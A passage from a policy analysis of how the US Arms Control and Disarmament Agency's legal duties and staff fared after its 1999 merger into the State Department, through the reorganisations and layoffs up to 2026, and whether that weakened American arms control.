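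Holum explained the new route to the president in a briefing on the eve of the merger, which Disarmament Diplomacy reprinted as *Absorption of ACDA Into State Department* (1999). He said the under secretary would be able to communicate "directly with the President through the Secretary", though it is hard to see how a message that goes through the Secretary is direct.

Suppose the under secretary thinks a missile sale to an ally would damage a treaty, but the regional bureau wants the sale. If the secretary of state sides with the bureau, the under secretary can still write to the president, but only through the secretary, who has just rejected the argument. The under secretary can make the case at an NSC meeting only if the president directs him to attend, and the president may not know that the under secretary objects.

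Holum thought the under secretary's freedom to disagree with the secretary in high-level meetings would preserve the agency's independent voice. He was unusually well placed to make this work because he had been both ACDA's director and acting under secretary since December 1997. The White House already knew him as the head of an agency, while his successors held only the lesser post of under secretary.

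Wulf and two colleagues reported in 2008 that George W. Bush's administration had not embraced the authority. All three had worked for ACDA as officials or consultants, and Holum commented on their drafts, so they had reasons to prefer the old system. But they conceded that the director's right had been "more theoretical than real", and they expected an under secretary would rarely use the newer authority even if a president revived it.

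They valued ACDA's separate seat in the interagency process more, because it let other departments hear the agency's views before the State Department could soften them. Losing it probably mattered more, since presidents settle few disputes themselves.

Vacancies have weakened the post further. No Senate-confirmed official held it from March 2007 to June 2009, from October 2016 to April 2018, or from October 2019 to July 2021. Another official stood in from January 2025 until Thomas DiNanno took office that October. A stand-in can in principle use the same authority but is poorly placed to challenge a secretary of state.

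### Negotiations

The secretary of state received slightly more power over negotiations than the agency's director had held. The director had managed American participation in arms control talks under both the president and the secretary, but led nonproliferation talks only when the president told him to. The amended section gives the secretary primary responsibility for both kinds of talks, under the president alone (U.S. Code). The secretary was also removed from the list of people who receive policy recommendations, because the secretary now makes them.

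The State Department used this authority to negotiate New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no agreed limit on the two countries' strategic forces. The department's legal responsibility for negotiating a replacement is as clear as ACDA's was.

The Act also allows the president to appoint special representatives, who can lead delegations with the rank of ambassador. Wulf held such a post for nuclear nonproliferation from 1999 to 2002. In 2008 he and his colleagues urged the next president to appoint at least two, one for nonproliferation treaties and one for arms control. They noted that the appointments would not require a new law.

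Congress's safeguard against unilateral disarmament remains in force, but since 1994 it has required a treaty or further legislation only for commitments that would limit American forces "in a militarily significant manner".

### Verification and the compliance report

Congress strengthened the verification duties after the merger. The secretary of state took over ACDA's verification reports to Congress. These reports must also cover any significant loss of the ability to verify agreements already in force. When assessing verification, the secretary must assume that the other side could use every method of concealment that the agreement does not expressly forbid. In November 1999 Congress gave the senior members of its foreign affairs committees the right to request a verification report on a proposal still under negotiation (U.S. Code).

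The same section requires the secretary to report how many professional staff each agency assigns full time to arms control verification, and how much of the department's research money goes to verification. If the department complies, Congress can track part of the government's expertise over time and see whether it shrinks.

The 1998 Act removed one safeguard, the director's right to join, or send a designee to, every interagency group whose work bore directly on whether the United States was keeping its own agreements. Eight months after the merger, Congress created an assistant secretary for verification and compliance and gave the new official a similar right, which covered verification and compliance matters generally.

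The new right has exceptions that the old text lacked. The assistant secretary cannot join a group on which the secretary or under secretary sits unless that superior sends him. The president can waive the right on national security grounds, and the heads of intelligence, defence and energy can do so for meetings about exceptionally sensitive information. But Congress must receive every waiver in writing, which makes it harder to exclude the official quietly (U.S. Code).

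The annual compliance report covers whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control commitments. ACDA's director used to prepare it and had to consult the head of intelligence. The secretary of state now prepares it and needs the head of intelligence to agree. Holum said the merger plan attached compliance review to the under secretary's own office to preserve the integrity of the reporting. The concern was reasonable, because the department would be accusing governments whose cooperation it wanted on other matters.

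From 1999 Congress also required the report to identify every open question about another country's compliance, and to cover each significant question again every year until the governments resolved it. In 2002 Congress moved the report's deadline from 31 January to 15 April.

The 2014 report is good evidence that the function survived the move, because the State Department used it to make a serious charge against a major power. It found that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement that eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. But the report came out in July, about three months late. The following year, Congress changed the law to require the director of national intelligence to send it a separate assessment of other countries' compliance by 15 June if the president misses the April deadline (U.S. Code).

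### Research and files

Research is still one of the secretary's four primary functions. It was once listed first, but the 1994 amendments, passed before the merger, put negotiation first.

The State Department inherited a weak research programme. ACDA still arranged research through outside contracts in its last years, according to the U.S. Government Manual's *United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1998), but the inspector general had found in 1992 that the agency could not do the research Congress expected. Wulf and colleagues' 2008 list of the daily work the State Department must be able to do includes monitoring information, making policy, consulting Congress and diplomacy, but not research. They also warned that the department had trouble competing for physical scientists. The department may well have paid for individual studies, but research does not appear to have been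 central to its work.

In 1989 Congress also ordered ACDA to maintain a comprehensive database on verification methods, research and technology, covering both existing and possible future treaties. Negotiators could have used it to look up what earlier specialists had tried. Congress put the order in a separate law from the 1961 Act, and the 1998 amendments did not change its wording, so it still requires "the Agency" to do the work. The general transfer rule makes this the State Department's responsibility. Congress has not amended the section since 1989, which suggests that nobody in Congress relies on the database.

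The law is more precise about negotiating records. Since 1994, it has required a detailed file on every arms control agreement to which the United States is a party and that was in force or under negotiation on or after 1 January 1990. This includes older agreements that were still in force in 1990, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The file must contain instructions to negotiators, position papers, cables, draft texts and all communications between the parties. The secretary must keep the records on paper and on "magnetic media".

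When Congress transferred this duty, it dropped the subsection that required ACDA's staff to take part in negotiating and implementing every agreement, which left the files better protected than the experience of the people who produced them.

The agency's general files are now in the National Archives, where researchers need old telephone books and organisation manuals to find their way through them.

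### What Congress repealed, and when

The repeals that took effect with the merger on 1 April 1999 removed the sections that had established the agency, its senior posts and its advisory committee. A secretary of state can still consult outsiders, but the Act no longer provides for a standing group of them. The repeals also removed the procedure for settling disputes between agencies, ACDA's inspector general, and a provision on specialists fluent in Russian or other languages of the former Soviet states.

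The reporting duties in force at the time of the merger fared better, probably because Congress itself received the reports. A committee is more likely to notice a missing report than to notice that an arms control official has stopped attending a meeting.

Congress repealed the requirement for arms control impact statements on 30 April 1994, before the merger, in a law whose declared purposes included strengthening ACDA. The requirement had always been difficult to enforce, because the section that imposed it also barred courts from compelling anyone to comply.

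Part of the section is still law. Departments must give the secretary of state full and timely access to information about nuclear weapons programmes and about other military programmes costing more than $250 million in total or $50 million a year. The secretary can therefore find out what the Pentagon is planning, but no longer has to tell Congress how those plans would affect arms control agreements. ACDA seems to have continued some of this work voluntarily, since the 1998 Government Manual still listed analysis of selected defence programmes among the agency's activities.

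The report on world military expenditures lasted much longer. ACDA published it annually, and in 1994 Congress passed a law requiring a public yearly report on military spending and arms transfers. The duty passed to the State Department in 1999, and Congress repealed it on 27 December 2021, according to *22 U.S.C. § 2593b*. The secretary of state is still generally responsible for public information on arms control, but that section no longer requires the department to publish the figures every year.

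## How did arms control fare inside the State Department?

ACDA's specialists kept their jobs when they moved to the State Department in April 1999, but the department reorganised its arms control bureaus four times between 2000 and 2025. The best-documented reorganisation, in 2005 and 2006, barely changed the number of posts but led many experienced people to leave. The latest, in July 2025, combined arms control and nonproliferation in one bureau as the department laid off more than 1,300 employees.

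### Two bureaus, then three

At first, the department had a Bureau of Arms Control and a Bureau of Nonproliferation. Both reported to the new under secretary for arms control and international security, as did the older Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, which handles arms sales and defence ties with allies. Officials call these the T bureaus, after "T", the department's shorthand for the under secretary's office.

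Congress worried about how well the department would verify and enforce agreements, so in late 1999 it created a Bureau of Verification and Compliance out of part of the Arms Control Bureau. The new bureau became fully operational on 1 February 2000, according to AllGov's *Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance*, an entry in a guide to federal agencies. It oversaw verification policy and resources, dealt with the intelligence agencies, and helped coordinate a fund for new verification technology. The split was meant to stop negotiators from judging their own treaties, as ACDA's had since the 1970s. That was a sound aim, but three bureaus could now claim a part in the same agreement.

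The table follows each kind of work through the later changes.

| Date | Arms control | Nonproliferation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Arms Control | Nonproliferation | Arms Control |
| February 2000 | Arms Control | Nonproliferation | Verification and Compliance |
| 2005–2006 | Divided between the other two bureaus | International Security and Nonproliferation | Verification, Compliance and Implementation |
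| October 2010 | Arms Control, Verification and Compliance | International Security and Nonproliferation | Arms Control, Verification and Compliance |
| November 2023 | Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability | International Security and Nonproliferation | Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability |
| July 2025 | Arms Control and Nonproliferation | Arms Control and Nonproliferation | Arms Control and Nonproliferation |

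### The inspector general's findings

In 2004 the department's inspector general examined the three bureaus to see how well the department had absorbed ACDA. An audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, *State Department* (2009), summarises the results.

The department distributed the work badly. Nonproliferation staff were overworked, while some people in the Arms Control Bureau were embarrassed at how little they had to do. The two bureaus had conflicting responsibilities for South Asia and North Korea, and some American negotiators reported to more than one bureau. There were too many senior managers, which left junior civil servants with poor prospects of promotion and made it hard to attract Foreign Service officers. Five years after the merger, the department still had no agreed description of the three bureaus' duties in its Foreign Affairs Manual, which defines each office's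 responsibilities.

The inspector general recommended merging the Arms Control and Nonproliferation bureaus and shrinking the verification bureau to a small specialised body. The department merged the first two but enlarged the verification bureau. Officials told GAO that Congress would accept the merger only on that condition.

Bad management was probably only part of the reason for the Arms Control Bureau's light workload. A bureau that supports negotiations has less to do when the president wants few of them, and its staff can look unnecessary even if a later president will need them.

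### The merger of 2005 and 2006

A task force began planning the merger in August 2004 but broke up without agreeing on anything. Colin Powell, the outgoing secretary of state, approved the merger anyway in December, and his successor, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed the decision in February 2005. A new under secretary then designed the structure, which the department sent to Congress on 29 July. He presented it as a shift from past threats, such as nuclear confrontation with the Soviet Union, to current ones.

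The new Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation had two offices for real and current threats, neither of which had existed before. One was for countering terrorists who sought nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the other was for intercepting illicit shipments of weapons technology. The enlarged verification bureau took over carrying out existing treaties with Russia and other former Soviet states.

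Cuts to the arms control negotiating staff made much of this possible. A senior official involved in the merger told GAO, as evidence of its success, that the staff working on strategic arms talks with Russia had gone from 22 people in three offices to four people in one. The staff for multilateral arms control went from 28 to 18. The department had treated a period when the risk seemed to have receded as if it were permanent. The cuts may have looked like sensible savings in 2005, but by 2009 the United States was negotiating New START.

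The department also handled the merger badly. It gave the job to a panel of four political appointees, none of whom had experience of such a reorganisation. They worked in near secrecy from a nine-page guide. They had no timetable because they wanted to finish quickly and did not know how long the work would take. They chose acting office directors without competition and passed over several experienced officials. Employees had to say which jobs they wanted before seeing job descriptions or knowing what each office would do.

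In October 2005 eleven employees of the new bureau complained in a memo to senior management that morale was poor and that they doubted the panel's impartiality. They asked the department to suspend the reorganisation until it had a full staffing plan. The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union, raised similar objections. The department added a career official to the panel and brought personnel experts and lawyers into its discussions, but continued the reorganisation.

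### What the auditors measured

GAO conducted its audit from September 2008 to July 2009. It interviewed the panel's members, read the department's memos and emails, and compared staff lists from 2004 and 2008, checking a random sample of at least a tenth of the names. It also judged the merger against eight practices for combining organisations, which it had drawn from a 2002 forum of business and government leaders.

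The department generally followed only one of the eight practices, leadership from the top, because two secretaries of state had backed the merger. It partly followed two others: appointing a team to run the process and communicating with staff. GAO found that it did not follow the remaining five: involving employees, setting guiding principles, setting goals and a timetable, defining a mission with measurable results, and holding managers accountable for the change through their performance plans.

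Those eight tests measure how well managers ran the merger, and an agency could pass them all and still lose the people it needed. The staffing tables in GAO's appendix are better evidence about expertise. In the version below, "merged bureaus" means the Arms Control and Nonproliferation bureaus for 2004 and their successor for 2008.

| Positions | Merged bureaus, 2004 | Verification, 2004 | Total, 2004 | Merged bureau, 2008 | Verification, 2008 | Total, 2008 |
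|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Service | 236 | 77 | 313 | 215 | 92 | 307 |
| Foreign Service | 41 | 7 | 48 | 32 | 11 | 43 |
| Borrowed staff and interns | 29 | 19 | 48 | 33 | 11 | 44 |
| Contractors | 7 | 23 | 30 | 11 | 29 | 40 |
| **All positions** | 314 | 126 | 440 | 291 | 143 | 434 |
| Senior civil service executives | 16 | 5 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Senior Foreign Service | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
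| Civil servants one rank below | 40 | 16 | 56 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Diplomats one rank below | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **All higher-ranking positions** | 70 | 21 | 91 | 68 | 32 | 100 |

(The 2004 total includes one post that the department had not yet assigned to either career service.)

The department had promised Congress that the merger would cut inefficiency, reduce the number of managers and end the overlap between bureaus. GAO concluded that the department could not show it had met these goals, partly because it had never defined success. The department did combine 30 offices and functions into 26, although the rows of GAO's table add up to 25. The number of senior executives fell from 27 to 20, but the ranks just below them grew by more, so the total number of higher-ranking staff rose from 91 to 100. The office that handled administration for all the bureaus grew from 44 people to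 50.

All the senior executive posts cut were in the Civil Service, which lost eight of its 21. The eight were all in the merged bureaus, where the number of Civil Service senior executives halved. The Foreign Service gained one post. A young physicist who joined one of these bureaus in 2008 could still hope to reach the rank just below the top, but had far fewer posts to aim for after that.

Total positions hardly changed between 2004 and 2008, but vacancies rose from 10 to 17 percent of Civil Service posts and from 17 to 28 percent of Foreign Service posts. The number of career posts fell by about 3 percent, but those vacancy rates imply that the number of people working in them fell by about 11 percent, from about 320 to about 285.

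Only five of the 24 office directors and special representatives from the Arms Control and Nonproliferation bureaus still worked in the T bureaus in October 2008. The office responsible for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, lost nine of its 14 staff in the reorganisation. In the 2006 fiscal year, 12 percent of the merged bureau's full-time civil servants left, compared with a department average of about 8 percent. GAO said that distrust of the process may have contributed to the departures, but the figures do not show how many people left for that reason, since some would have retired anyway.

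The merger did not attract more diplomats, although that was one of its aims. In 2004 and 2005, about 12 percent of Foreign Service officers in the Nonproliferation Bureau were promoted each year, compared with 40 percent in the regional bureaus. Only two officers in the merged bureau were promoted between 2006 and 2008. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also drew diplomats away, but even without them, ambitious officers had good reason to avoid the T bureaus, because the regional bureaus preferred to reward regional experience.

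### The former officials' diagnosis

Wulf and colleagues had reached a similar view a year before GAO. In a report they wrote with help from other former officials and gave to a Senate subcommittee in May 2008, they said the department had lost a significant number of civil servants, cut the senior posts that specialists could hope to reach, and given several office directorships to Foreign Service officers. They thought some diplomats were well suited to such posts, but that the work required deep knowledge of the field, which the Foreign Service gave its members little reason to acquire.

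The group had a stake in the subject, as at least two of its members had left the government around the time of the merger. Allan Krass, a physicist, left in 2005, and Linda Gallini, who had headed offices dealing with the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left in 2006. GAO's figures nevertheless confirm what the group said about senior civil service posts, though they are less clear about diplomats. The number of Foreign Service posts fell, so diplomats were not taking over the bureaus as a whole, but their share of senior executive posts rose from six of 27 in 2004 to seven of 20 in 2008.

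Wulf and colleagues also thought the merged bureau had too many jobs. Its responsibilities included six treaties, five export control regimes, three international organisations, missile defence, nuclear terrorism and resolutions in the UN General Assembly. They thought the verification bureau was heavily overstaffed. It had about 140 positions, and they estimated that an office of 10 to 15 people could do everything the law required of the bureau.

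Wulf's group disagreed with Congress, which had just insisted on enlarging the verification bureau. The group wanted more people negotiating agreements and persuading other governments to support them. The members of Congress who protected the bureau wanted to be sure somebody was checking for violations. A department with plenty of specialists could have done both, but in 2008 the two sides were competing for the same small staff.

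The group preferred creating a new bureau devoted to arms control. If that proved too difficult, they suggested moving arms control into the verification bureau. They also urged the department to win back people who had left, recruit scientists, and make a posting in a specialist bureau count towards diplomats' promotion. Some members also discussed restoring a separate agency.

### The changes of 2010 and 2023

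President Barack Obama's administration roughly followed the fallback that Wulf's group had suggested. In 2010 it moved several offices from the nonproliferation bureau into the verification bureau, which became the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, recalls that Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opposed putting arms control and verification in one bureau. The change undid the separation that Congress had imposed ten years earlier. It also gave the department a bureau named for arms control again, five years after it had abolished the last one. The new bureau had 141 employees in 2014, about the same as the number of positions its predecessor had in 2008, though it had taken on more work.

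In November 2023 the State Department renamed the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. The bureau still prepared the annual compliance report, but for the first time since 2000, none of the bureaus reporting to the under secretary for arms control and international security had "verification" in its title.

### The merger and layoffs of July 2025

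On 22 April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan to cut the department's bureaus and offices from 734 to 602 and its staff in the United States by 15 percent. The plan would merge the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus under one assistant secretary. The under secretary would also take over counterterrorism, the fight against drug trafficking and other international crime, and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats.

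After the Supreme Court lifted an order blocking the plan, the department sent out layoff notices on 11 July. They went to 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service members, all based in the United States, according to an internal memo cited in TRT World's *Will the State Department's loss of seasoned diplomats diminish America's global sway?* Another notice to staff put total departures, including voluntary ones, at nearly 3,000, according to reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of CNN's reporting. Most of the civil servants were to lose their jobs after 60 days of administrative leave and the diplomats after 120.

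These totals cover the whole department, and most of the people counted did not work on arms control. But more than four-fifths of those dismissed were civil servants, and the arms control bureaus rely heavily on the Civil Service for their specialists. In 2008, 307 of the bureaus' 350 career posts were in the Civil Service.

The evidence about arms control itself is patchy. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* (2025) reported that the department had eliminated the entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team. An office in the same field, which handled the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had lost nine of its 14 staff in the 2005–2006 merger.

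The Foreign Service Journal (2025) published a first-hand account by a senior adviser on chemical and biological weapons who received a layoff notice on 11 July. The adviser, a civil servant with a doctorate in the physical sciences, had managed nonproliferation programmes worth more than $50 million. Congress had established the adviser's office by law, which kept it on the organisation chart but, by the adviser's account, did not protect its staff. The department cut "virtually all working-level federal positions" there. The adviser wrote that equivalent offices in the same bureau lost nobody, not even staff still on probation. The account is specific, but it is a single anonymous source with an obvious grievance.

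In late September, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Rubio about reports that the department had lost senior experts and eliminated posts in nuclear testing, verification, multilateral nuclear diplomacy and chemical weapons. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. John Garamendi, asked which experts had left, how long each had served, and which of the remaining officials had experience negotiating with Russia or China. It also asked who would develop options for replacing New START, which had less than five months to run, and whether the department would rehire people with unique skills. The members asked Rubio to answer by 20 October. Their questions show what Congress did not know, but the letter adds no numbers or names to the reports of losses, so it is weaker evidence of how much expertise the department had lost.

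### The department's defence

Rubio told reporters that the department was eliminating positions, "not people". The department told staff in a notice that it had aimed the cuts at duplicate offices and work outside its core functions. In May 2026 a spokesman, Tommy Pigott, rejected the claim that the department was hollowing itself out and said the layoffs had not harmed its ability to plan and respond to events. *As global crises multiply*, a CNN report by Hansler, included Pigott's comments alongside those of nearly a dozen former officials who disagreed.

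In March 2026, Under Secretary DiNanno made the fullest case for merging the two bureaus, before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) called the merger "long overdue". He said the bureaus had often been at odds and now worked together under one assistant secretary, Christopher Yeaw. He also said that a central office now handled relations with Congress and the press for all the T bureaus, which partly answers the legislators' complaint that each of the old bureaus had lost its own office for this work.

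His description of the rivalry is believable. The inspector general had complained of unproductive competition between bureaus in 2004, and GAO found that staff still complained of overlap in 2009, although the department had reorganised twice in between.

The results DiNanno listed were mostly in nonproliferation and trade. In its first six months or so, the bureau had brought one civil nuclear cooperation agreement into force and finished negotiating five more. It had sent over 100 diplomatic requests to stop shipments that could help make illicit missiles. Visa denials to protect sensitive technology had more than doubled in 2025. He said the United States was talking to other nuclear powers about nuclear arms control and had made significant progress, but he reported no agreement. He described an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons as a goal for the near future. He did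 not say how many people worked in the merged bureau or how many specialists had left.

### Does it matter how many bureaus there are?

Lowell Schwartz and Anthony Wier, both former deputy assistant secretaries of state (Schwartz under President Joe Biden), criticised the staff cuts but defended the merger. In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Schwartz and Wier (2025) argued that going from two assistant secretaries to one would not undermine the work. They said the main obstacles to agreements were in Moscow and Beijing. They also said foreign diplomats found the line between the two bureaus hard to understand, since both had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear affairs. In their view, how well the department funded and supported its specialists would matter much more than whether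 they worked in one bureau or two.

They also thought a bigger portfolio would give the under secretary more power. Presidents of both parties had given important negotiations to special envoys who sometimes ignored the specialists. An under secretary who controlled most security aid could tell a foreign government that the aid depended on its nonproliferation record. To use that power, the office would need more people. In fiscal year 2024, it had the smallest staff of any policy under secretary's office, and the next smallest was almost 50 percent larger.

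Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, drew the opposite conclusion from the same plan. Current and former officials had told the association that one assistant secretary and an under secretary with more to oversee would have less time for arms control. DiNanno's testimony gives this worry some support. By then he oversaw five bureaus, three other offices and a combined budget of $9.1 billion, and he told the senators that arms control was "only one part of my portfolio".

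The experience of 2005 and 2006 mostly supports Schwartz and Wier. The number of bureaus fell from three to two then as well, but the lasting harm came from specialists leaving and from the loss of senior posts that might have kept others. But Schwartz and Wier treat the merger and the loss of staff as separate decisions, when in practice the two have gone together. A merger requires managers to decide which jobs are duplicates, and it prompts people who can easily find work elsewhere to look for it. Schwartz and Wier published their article in June 2025, about three weeks before the layoffs. By their own test of how well the department looked after its specialists, the reported losses that followed were a bad sign.

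With only one assistant secretary, the department also has fewer officials whose main job is to argue for agreements. At a conference held by the military command responsible for nuclear forces, Yeaw said that suspected secret Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume nuclear explosive testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. He presented testing and arms control as mutually reinforcing, and he may be right that preparing to test would strengthen the American position in negotiations. But he was the department's senior arms control specialist below the under secretary, and there was no longer a second assistant secretary in the field who might argue against such preparations.

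### Staffing by the end of 2026

The department finished dismissing nearly 250 Foreign Service officers in May 2026, ten months after sending them notices. AFSA estimated that about 2,000 had left in 2025 for all reasons, including retirement. The department had started hiring new diplomats by then, but recruits will take a long time to replace people with decades of experience.

Democrats in Congress proposed a bill that would let Foreign Service officers whom the administration had forced out return without retaking the entrance test, Newhouse (2026) reported in July in *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say U.S. is paying the price*. The exemption would do little for arms control, because most of the specialists in that field are civil servants.

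At least six more senior officials left between mid-October and December, including the legal adviser and the head of policy planning, according to Hindustan Times' *State Department legal adviser latest among high-level departures*. None of the six it named held an arms control post.

The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (December 2026) described a loss that went beyond the agency and included trained people, working routines, professional relationships and the capacity to prepare for talks before they begin. The size of that loss is still uncertain, because neither DiNanno's testimony nor the legislators' letter gives a count of specialists to compare with GAO's figures for 2008. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. They can then at least demand the verification staffing figures that the law already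 requires, without passing a bill.

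## Did the merger weaken US arms control?

The merger probably left the United States less prepared to negotiate, but it was not the main cause of any treaty's failure between 1999 and 2026. The main causes were presidents who did not want agreements, a Senate that could block them, Russian violations, and China's refusal to negotiate. A team led from inside the State Department negotiated New START in about a year, which would have been very hard if the merger had destroyed the government's expertise.

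### What the harm claim predicts

When ACDA closed, the Arms Control Association questioned whether the State Department would keep the technical expertise and institutional memory that good policy required. It also said that the department would now have to tell the president about opportunities for arms control even when they caused trouble with other countries. Together with Keeny's and Rust's objections, these concerns lead to three predictions for the years after 1999: presidents would receive fewer options for arms control, the department would more often put regional diplomacy ahead of arms control, and American negotiators would come to talks less well prepared.

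The most useful cases for testing these predictions are those in which a president wanted an agreement and relied on the State Department to get it. Counting treaties before and after 1999 does not test them, because ACDA was already weak by then and relations with Russia and China changed for other reasons. A failure after 1999 under a president who did not want arms control advice is also weak evidence about the merger, because ACDA had little influence under such presidents. The prediction about options is the hardest to check, because there is no record of proposals that nobody wrote.

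### The treaty record

| Year | Event | President | Main causes | Likely effect of the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Senate rejects the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Clinton | Republican opposition | None |
| 2002 | US leaves the ABM Treaty | George W. Bush | President's wish for missile defences | Very small |
| 2002 | Moscow Treaty has no verification rules of its own | George W. Bush | Both presidents had already chosen their cuts | Possible but small |
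| 2010 | US and Russia sign New START | Obama | Strong presidential backing | Possibly some delay |
| 2019 | US leaves the INF Treaty | Trump | Russian violation | Very small |
| 2020 | US leaves the Open Skies Treaty | Trump | Russian violations, president's preference | Very small |
| 2026 | New START expires with no successor | Trump | Russia's suspension, US insistence on including China | Small and indirect |

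Clinton supported the test ban treaty, and ACDA had led its negotiation. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, well short of the two-thirds needed. The merger was only six months old and ACDA's specialists had moved to the State Department together, so the government had not had time to lose much of its expertise on the treaty. Clinton had secured a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by agreeing to give up ACDA, but this did not win over Helms, who still chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the test ban too.

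Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state in Donald Trump's first term, described the later losses in a 2024 speech published on his website, New Paradigms Forum. He says the ABM Treaty ended because of North Korea. As North Korean missiles improved in the late 1990s, limits designed for a contest with Moscow also restricted defences against a much smaller enemy. Clinton negotiated small changes in how the two countries interpreted the treaty, but Bush decided these were not enough and withdrew.

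Even if a stronger arms control adviser would have offered Bush a way to amend the treaty instead, keeping ACDA would not have guaranteed him one. After the merger, the ACDA director's advisory role passed to an under secretary, who from 2001 to 2005 was John Bolton. Laura Kennedy, a retired American ambassador, calls him a "long-avowed opponent of arms control agreements" in *Getting State Back into Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2021). Bush would have appointed ACDA's director as well, and he could have chosen Bolton or someone who agreed with him, much as Reagan had chosen directors who opposed arms control.

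The dispute over missile defence also ended START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Ford says that Russia's parliament refused to ratify it. Linton Brooks, the last chief American negotiator of the 1991 START treaty, which cut both countries' long-range nuclear forces, gives a more exact account in *How to Succeed at Arms Control Despite Tough Odds* (2021). He says the Russian parliament did pass a ratification law, but on condition that the United States ratify a set of 1997 agreements about missile defence. The Senate had already declared in 1996, while ACDA was still independent, that approving START II did not oblige the United States to accept any change to the ABM Treaty.

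Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002. According to Ford, it only wrote down cuts that each president had already announced, and Russia wanted a treaty for its symbolism. The treaty relied on START's inspections. START expired on 5 December 2009 and New START did not take effect until 5 February 2011, so for fourteen months neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces. Of the decisions in the table, an independent ACDA would have been most likely to contest the reliance on START's inspections, because assessing verification was one of its legal duties, though Bush could still have overruled it.

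Russia began testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty in 2008, according to Ford, but the United States did not publicly accuse it until 2014. The State Department may have put diplomacy ahead of arms control, since it was trying to improve relations with Moscow for part of that time. But the department did eventually make the accusation, and Ford's phrase "as we now understand" suggests that officials learned of the early tests only later. Ford says Washington did little about the violation for several years after 2014. Trump withdrew from the treaty in 2019, after Russia had deployed the missile.

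Trump left the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, the following year. Ford blames Russian restrictions on flights and says that Russia tried to use the treaty's rules to gain recognition of its annexation of Crimea. Kennedy puts more emphasis on the president, listing a series of agreements that Trump had left or threatened to leave by January 2021. She points out that a president can leave a ratified treaty without a vote in Congress, whereas joining one requires 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 senators vote. Because of this imbalance, the United States would have lost treaties under a hostile president even if the State Department had kept every specialist.

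### Blame abroad and at home

Ford argues that countries can reach arms control agreements only if they distrust each other enough to need them but do not regard each other as mortal enemies. He thinks that the United States and Russia were friendly enough in 2002 that they hardly had to negotiate the Moscow Treaty, but had moved towards mortal enmity by 2022. If he is right, no agency could have produced a new treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

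Ford has a reason to stress Russian conduct, since he served in the administration that left two of the treaties. His theory also fits poorly with what happened as New START approached its end. In autumn 2025 Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called the idea good but never formally answered, according to a Reuters story relayed by Fakti.bg (*Reuters*, 2026). The offer would not have restored inspections, which had stopped in 2020, but it suggests that at least one modest agreement was available when Ford's theory predicts none.

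In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Michael Albertson (2026) by contrast puts much of the blame on Moscow and Beijing. He says Russia undermined existing treaties and made extreme demands, and China refused to negotiate while rapidly building up its arsenal. Both also rejected American offers of restraint on matters they had complained about, such as missile defence.

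He also criticises the arms control community itself, arguing that it lost touch with military realities and with Republicans by tying its proposals to the abolition of nuclear weapons, and that it failed to win a strong voice in the Defense Department. He prefers proposals that deal with an immediate security problem, and that defence officials help to write, to those that mainly set a high standard for other countries to meet. He suggests a treaty with Russia built around inspections and exchanges of information rather than numerical limits.

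Albertson also writes that much of the community's practical knowledge of negotiating, ratifying and verifying agreements "has vanished". This would strongly support the claim that the merger did harm, but his only source is Kennedy's article, and her view is milder. She says that the State Department's experienced practitioners had "thinned out" since the great age of nuclear negotiations, especially among diplomats, but that the Civil Service still had outstanding experts. She blames the first Trump administration for many of the departures and says that each reorganisation since 1999 "left scar tissue". Albertson does not mention the merger when he discusses blame. If his criticism of the community is correct, it may count against an independent agency, since specialists who work apart from the Pentagon can more easily lose touch with what its officers will accept.

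China's refusal has little to do with how the US government is organised. Chinese officials have long argued that the United States and Russia must cut their far larger arsenals first, as the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) explains. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023, but China later suspended the talks over US arms sales to Taiwan.

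The United States did lose an arms control dialogue because of those sales, which were a matter of regional policy. Joe Biden's administration also broke off strategic stability talks with Russia in 2022, after three meetings, because of the invasion of Ukraine. But both were the sort of decision presidents make themselves, and ACDA's director could only have argued against them.

### New START

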